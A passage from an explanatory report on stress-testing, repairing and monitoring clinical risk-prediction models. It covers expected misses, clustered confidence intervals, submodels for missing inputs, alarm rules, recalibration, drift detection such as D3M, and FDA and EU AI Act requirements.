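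Steadiness alone is a poor goal, because a model can achieve it by underestimating real changes in a patient's condition. *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the SOFA score of organ failure. In plots of individual stays, its predictions were closest for patients who were stable or changing gradually. For one patient whose score swung between about 8 and 16 over four weeks, it underestimated the peaks by two to three points. Most training patients were stable, so the model had learned to predict little change. The training data also included too few unstable patients, because the researchers kept only patients with complete records, which those whose condition changes fast are less likely to have.

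An unsteady score also creates work that patient-level measures do not count. *P-WIN deployment*, a paper on a warning system for children's intensive care, points out that evaluations of earlier systems counted patients or admissions, although staff have to deal with every alert. Suppose a system flags ten patients, three of them correctly, so its patient-level precision is 30%. If those three set off two alerts each, and the other seven set off six each because their scores hover around the threshold, only 6 of 48 alerts are correct, or 12.5%. Hospitals should therefore measure precision per alert and the number of alerts per patient per day.

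### From a pass rate to expected misses

A stress test's pass rate does not measure how often a model will fail in practice, because testers choose the mix of cases. That choice can change a result substantially even when every patient is real. In *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN*, the AUPRC of the forecast-based score rose from 0.017 to 0.151 when the evaluation used a selected set of negative cases. Most of the increase occurred because the selection made the outcome almost eight times as common in the test data (8.07% instead of 1.04%).

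To estimate how many patients a failure could affect, an evaluator needs to know how common the scenario is:

Expected misses = number of stays × share that match the scenario × share missed

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 stays a year, 30 of them match a stress-test scenario, and the model misses 66% of such cases, the main figure reported by Pias and colleagues. The model would be expected to miss about 20 patients a year (10,000 × 0.003 × 0.66). That is only 0.2% of all stays, because the 66% applies only to stays that match the scenario. It could still be a serious problem, since each of the 20 patients may be in immediate danger.

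The estimate assumes that the model performs as badly on real patients as on synthetic ones. It may do better, because real patients in danger tend to have several abnormal readings at once. A hospital that can count 30 matching stays in its records can also run the model on them. If the model missed 20 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 49% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it comes from real patients. Synthetic cases are most useful for conditions so rare that the hospital has at most two or three examples.

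Scenarios also differ in how much harm a missed alert causes. In the invented example below, the last two columns show the chance that a missed alert leads to serious harm and the resulting number of patients harmed. The chance accounts for staff who notice the problem without the alert.

| Scenario | Stays per 10,000 | Share missed | Expected misses | Chance of harm per miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
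| Very slow breathing | 5 | 100% | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Very low blood pressure | 30 | 66% | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| High fever | 300 | 20% | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |

The three miss rates average 62%, or 25% when weighted by frequency, because fever is by far the most common scenario and the model handles it fairly well. Slow breathing has the highest miss rate and fever has the most misses, but missed low blood pressure causes the most harm. A hospital that fixed slow breathing first because it had the lowest pass rate would be making a mistake, though not a large one.

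The harm column is the weakest part of such a table because the chance of harm usually has to come from clinicians' judgement, while frequencies can come from the hospital's records and miss rates from the test. It makes sense to try a range of values for harm and see whether the order of the scenarios changes. If the chance of harm from a missed case of slow breathing were 50% instead of 30%, that scenario would move to the top.

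### How certain is a pass rate?

Synthetic cases are easy to generate, so stress tests often have very large samples, and the usual formulas then give very narrow confidence intervals. The LSTM detected 37.8% of the cases with one abnormal vital sign. All 7,075 cases in that test set came from only five patients, so they are not independent, and the usual 95% margin of error, about one percentage point, does not apply.

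A standard correction gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

Effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of cases per seed record, and ρ is the correlation between results for cases from the same seed. With five seeds, m is 1,415. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 7,075 cases are worth only about 50 independent cases, and the margin of error grows to 13 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only ten. Adding more values for each vital sign barely helps, but adding seed records would, since 500 seeds with 14 cases each would be worth about 3,000 independent cases at a correlation of 0.1.

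Evaluators can get a valid confidence interval by resampling whole seed records, with all their cases, instead of single cases. This needs at least a few dozen seeds to work well. The interval then shows how the result might change with different patients, but not with retraining. Uddin and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary performance measures. Their confidence intervals cover only the sampling of test patients, and they report the variation between training runs separately. The error bars in Pias and colleagues' figures mostly show variation between training runs, so they give little information about how the models would respond to different seed patients.

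### Fixing the scenarios in advance

A tester who tries enough scenarios will find a failure in almost any model. If 20 independent scenarios each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Conversely, a developer can drop the scenarios that a model fails and report a high pass rate for the rest.

The best protection is a plan, written before running the model, that fixes the scenarios, the seed records, the expected answers, the alert threshold and the size of failure that matters. Siddappa and colleagues did much of this in their study of model updates. They first noticed the loss of alerts in an exploratory analysis of deaths and intensive-care admissions, which had only about 24 relevant patients in each test set. They then predicted in writing that the same would happen for hospital admissions, where there were about 889, and it did. Before training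 any model on the second hospital's data, they recorded four more predictions, and all four held.

Testers who fix their plan in advance can still search for unexpected failures, and they often discover the most important ones that way. But a failure found by searching should count as a lead until it appears again in seed records that the search did not use.

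## Acting on a failed stress test

Once a failure has recurred in fresh seed records, a hospital can repair the model, add a safeguard around it, or stop using it for the affected patients. The right choice depends on the fault. For example, a better way to fill in missing values won't help a model that doesn't account for slow breathing, and an alarm for slow breathing won't correct predicted risks that are too low across the whole hospital.

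| Failure | Possible response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions go wrong when an input is missing | Train with masked data | A new model to validate |
| | Submodels for common gaps | Many formulas to check and maintain |
| | Ask for the measurement | Staff time and delay |
| The model misses a deterioration | Alarm rules that run before the model | More false alarms |
| | Constraints on the direction of an effect | Possible conflict with outcomes under treatment |
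| | Detection of unusual patients | Many referrals to staff |
| The patient population changes | Recalibration | Needs recent outcomes and leaves the ranking unchanged |
| | Retraining | Needs more outcomes and can do harm elsewhere |
| | Monitoring | False alarms and missed changes |

### Making predictions with fewer inputs

Masked training hides some inputs so that the model learns to predict without them, and it made the covid-19 network of Çallı and colleagues more robust. Developers should hide inputs in the combinations that tend to go missing together, because a network trained with only single blood counts missing has not been prepared for a broken analyser, which can remove several at once. Artificial gaps carry no information about the patient, so adding many of them weakens whatever the model had learned from real gaps. The model is then somewhat less accurate while measuring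 habits stay the same, but has some protection when they change.

Submodels handle missing inputs without changing the main model. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, built them for STRATIFY, which uses 13 inputs to identify patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home from the emergency department. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 1,434 of 3,970 patients with acute heart failure (36%) lacked at least one input, so the original formula couldn't score them.

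The researchers derived each submodel from the full formula and the hospital's own records. Suppose the full log-odds are −3 + 0.1 × breathing rate + 0.5 × lactate, and a regression in local patients estimates lactate as 0.4 + 0.05 × breathing rate. Substituting that estimate gives a formula for patients without a lactate result:

Log-odds = −3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05) × breathing rate = −2.8 + 0.125 × breathing rate

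Breathing rate gets a larger weight because it now partly stands in for lactate. The predictions are almost the same as with regression imputation, but the software only has to pick a formula and do simple arithmetic. This helps because IT teams at several emergency departments found even fairly simple imputation very hard to run in their record systems.

Nine inputs could be missing, and Sun and colleagues built a submodel for every combination of up to three missing inputs (9 + 36 + 84 = 129 submodels). They kept a submodel only if it identified low-risk patients at least as reliably as the full model and if every submodel with fewer of the same inputs missing did too. The second condition ensured that no patient would lose a score when a missing result arrived. The 80 submodels they kept could produce scores for 864 of the 1,434 patients the full model could not score, which raised the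 share of all patients with a score from 64% to 86%.

The full model was a weak benchmark, with an AUROC of only 0.62 at Vanderbilt. Among the 5% of test patients it ranked as lowest-risk, 90% had no serious event within 30 days. That group was only about 40 of the 794 test patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 77% to 96%. Sun and colleagues also selected the submodels using the same test patients on whom they report results, so some submodels probably qualified by luck.

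### When to ask for another measurement

Staff can often just measure the missing value, but asking for every missing value would waste their time. In July 2026, Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, proposed a way to decide, called Feature Sufficiency Analysis:

1. Draw 100 plausible sets of values for the missing inputs, using the patient's recorded values and data from past patients.
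2. Run the frozen model on each of the 100 completed records.
3. If all 100 scores fall on the same side of the alert threshold, accept the prediction. Otherwise, ask for more data.

For the woman whose breathing rate nobody recorded, plausible rates of 21, 26 and 32 breaths per minute give risks of about 15%, 23% and 35%. These risks fall on both sides of the 22% threshold, so a nurse should count her breaths.

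Jin and colleagues tested the method with two random forests, revealing each patient's inputs one at a time, from most to least important, until the decision was stable.

| | Heart surgery patients | US outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Ventilation for over 24 hours | Death within 10 years |
| Inputs | 12 | 35 |
| Test patients | 1,848 | 2,689 |
| Needed at most half the inputs | 86% | 91% |
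| AUROC in those patients | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| AUROC in the remaining patients | 0.79 | 0.46 |

In a separate analysis that added the cheapest tests first, about 75% of the surgical patients reached a stable decision without a heart ultrasound. These results are optimistic, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge for the main analysis, because real gaps do not conveniently spare the most important inputs. The low AUROCs in the last row are also partly a consequence of the selection. The remaining patients mostly have scores close to the threshold, and patients with similar scores are hard to rank. (The paper's text gives the surgical model a precision of 0.94, but its table gives 0.57, which fits the other figures much better.)

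A stable prediction can still be wrong. Among the surgical patients who needed at most half the inputs, the model missed 31% of those who later needed prolonged ventilation. Getting 100 matching scores also doesn't guarantee stability. If the missing values had a 3% chance of reversing the decision, all 100 draws would still agree about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

The method also can't detect when a model wrongly ignores an input. The benchmark's channel-wise LSTM barely reacted to breathing rate, so no plausible rate would change its decision, and the software wouldn't flag a missing rate as worth measuring. A hospital should therefore use the method only with a model that has passed its deterioration tests. Two of the researchers have applied for a patent on the method.

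### Catching emergencies that the model misses

An alarm rule alerts staff when a measurement is dangerous, whatever the model predicts. Pias and colleagues recommended building in such rules after resampling failed to make their LSTM more responsive. A rule triggered by any breathing rate below 8 breaths per minute would catch all the very slow breathing their models missed, provided somebody recorded the rate. The rule has to run before imputation, because a default value of 16 would stop it from triggering.

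Rules cause false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks 500 patients every hour, and 0.1% of the readings are falsely extreme because of a loose sensor. A single rule would then produce 12 false alarms a day. Waiting for a second abnormal reading would prevent only some of them, because a sensor can stay loose for hours, and it would also delay real alarms. Rules also go off for patients whose doctors accept an abnormal value, such as a deliberately low oxygen saturation. The hospital still needs the model because rules miss patients with five slightly abnormal readings.

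Developers can also constrain the direction of an input's effect. When they train a decision-tree model, for example, the software can reject any split that would lower the predicted risk as lactate rises. For a vital sign that is dangerous at both ends, they can replace the raw reading with two inputs:

Excess = max(0, breathing rate − 20)

Deficit = max(0, 12 − breathing rate)

If neither input is allowed to lower the predicted risk, the prediction can't fall as the breathing rate moves further from the range of 12 to 20. But it can stay flat, because a weight of zero satisfies the constraint, and training data with few extreme values may well produce one. A constraint can also make a model less accurate under current care. For example, a pneumonia model that isn't allowed to lower the risk for asthma will predict too many deaths among patients with asthma, because they are treated intensively.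 That error is acceptable if doctors use the model to decide whom to send home.

Another safeguard compares each record with the training data and refers patients to a clinician if their records look too different. Guan and colleagues warn that a single extreme laboratory result can produce a confident but wrong prediction. But most unusual patients get good predictions. Suppose the model's predictions are badly wrong for 1% of patients because their records are unusual, and the detector flags 80% of these patients and 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, it refers 107 to staff, of whom only 8, or about one in 13, need the referral.

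Many ordinary patients also have at least one unusual value. If a detector flags any value outside the middle 99% of the training data, and a record has 17 independent inputs, it flags 16% of ordinary patients (1 − 0.99¹⁷). The share can be much higher at a different hospital. In Chicago, the algorithm that Burkhart and colleagues used flagged nearly half of all stays, although an unusual record did not indicate a less accurate prediction of death. Staff could limit their review to records that are both unusual and medically alarming, but a simple rule that flags medically alarming records works about as well.

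### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration is the cheapest response to a change in the patient population. It keeps the model and adjusts its output:

New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Sun and colleagues had to recalibrate before building their submodels, because 26% of the Vanderbilt patients had a serious event, compared with 12% in the original STRATIFY study. If only *a* changed, the predicted odds would need to rise by a factor of about 2.6, which would turn a predicted risk of 5% into 12%. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can correct risks that are too low on average but can't move up a patient whom the model wrongly ranks near the bottom.

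Retraining can also change the ranking. Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, started from PREDICT v3, an existing breast cancer model, and re-estimated its weights on data from 6,049 women in a clinical trial. The average gap between predicted and observed survival fell from 4.2 percentage points to 0.7 or less. A new random forest and a combination of several models did about as well. They could also make predictions for women with missing data, whereas PREDICT v3 gave no valid prediction for about a quarter of the trial's patients.

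The better calibration held up in 27,064 patients from a US cancer registry, but the benefit was limited in another trial whose patients had quite different characteristics. A model corrected for one population may therefore need further correction before it is used in another.

Retraining can also worsen a model's predictions for patients it previously predicted well. As Subasri and colleagues adapted their Toronto mortality model with more and more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals steadily declined. Guan and colleagues warn that this loss, known as forgetting, can affect rare conditions and particular patient groups, which stress tests are meant to protect. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing older cases into the new training data or by freezing parts of the network.

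### Monitoring without outcomes

A hospital that waits for outcomes may learn of a problem late, especially if the model predicts survival over several years. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends tracking substitutes, such as the distribution of predicted risks and input values, separately for different patient groups, and regularly checking the model against new outcomes. However, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often don't record the characteristic that defines the group that has become more common.

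Subasri and colleagues retrained their mortality model whenever they detected a shift in its outputs. In their simulations, this worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training led to forgetting and overfitting.

They report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 over a frozen model during the pandemic. The figure is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the frozen model's AUROC would have to be 0.56 or less, far below the 0.75 to 0.87 they report for various diagnostic groups. It may be a misprint. They also seem to have chosen the settings on the same period they used for the evaluation, which would make the result look better.

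A shift in the data doesn't always make predictions worse, and a monitor that reacts to every shift will waste people's time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to detect only the harmful ones. Their method, D3M, relies on disagreement between slightly different versions of a model:

1. Train a network whose last layer represents many plausible versions of the decision rule.
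2. Draw repeated samples of held-out patients from the original population. In each sample, find the version that disagrees with the main model about the most patients, and record that share.
3. Calculate the same share for each batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the recorded shares.

The versions should give similar predictions for patients like those in the training data and different ones where the training data don't determine the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this method, D3M, on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018, it lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then introduced patients from other age groups, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change. All the competing methods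 detected it too, so D3M's advantage in these records was mainly its low rate of false alarms.

On small batches of heart-disease data from different hospitals, D3M detected the harmful shift 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the rates varied widely between runs. With 50 patients, a simpler method that trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones detected it 98% of the time. At D3M's 10% false-alarm rate, weekly checks would produce about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Because D3M needs a neural network with a special last layer, a hospital can't attach it directly to an existing decision-tree model.

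Methods that check only a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. If a new treatment saves more patients, for example, the inputs and outputs look the same as before, and only outcome data can show that the predicted risks are now too high.

### Retesting after a repair

The old test cases are not enough to evaluate a repaired model. If developers add artificial patients who breathe five times a minute for 48 hours to the training data, the model may learn to recognize those records and still miss a patient whose breathing rate drops from 16 to 7 overnight. The tester therefore needs seed records, values and time courses that the developers have not used.

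The tester also has to repeat the evaluation on ordinary patients, because a repair can cause new errors for them. Siddappa and colleagues studied an emergency-department update that caused new errors for patients without laboratory results. It is useful to score the same patients with the old and new versions and list who gained or lost an alert.

Any test of a repair should cover the whole system, including any alarm rules, and count the extra work for staff. If a repaired system detects ten more deteriorating patients a year but adds five alerts a day, staff answer about 180 extra alerts for each additional patient detected. The hospital should decide beforehand how many extra alerts per patient it would accept.

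### What guidelines and regulators ask for

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Missing data | Robustness | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Advice for authors of studies | Report how the study handled gaps and how users should handle unavailable inputs | Report performance in key patient groups | No specific requirement |
| PROBAST+AI | Advice for people who appraise studies | Judge whether the analysis handled gaps properly | Judge the risk of bias and the fit to the intended patients | No specific requirement |
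| FDA lifecycle guidance | Advice, apparently still in draft | Manage data quality throughout the product's life | Validate in representative populations | Watch for declining performance |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, but not yet applicable to AI medical devices as high-risk systems | Use data that are as complete and error-free as possible | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Collect performance data throughout the system's life |

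TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting prediction-model studies, and Subasri and colleagues followed it. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge the quality of such studies. Neither has a specific item for stress testing. Journals can make following a checklist a condition of publication, but this does not make it legally binding.

US law requires many medical devices to have authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes non-binding guidance on how to comply. Under its final guidance of August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. It could cover regular recalibration, for example, but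 a repair outside the plan may need a new submission.

The FDA published the broader lifecycle guidance as a draft in January 2025. In it, the agency expects developers to validate a product across representative populations and monitor it for drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority B-list of planned guidance.

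The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already on the market by then must meet them only if its design changes significantly, so a major repair could bring an older model under the new rules. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

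The EU's existing device law already obliges manufacturers to monitor medical software after sale, so these dates don't leave it unregulated. The relation between the two laws may change again. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The European Parliament was due to vote on revising the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).
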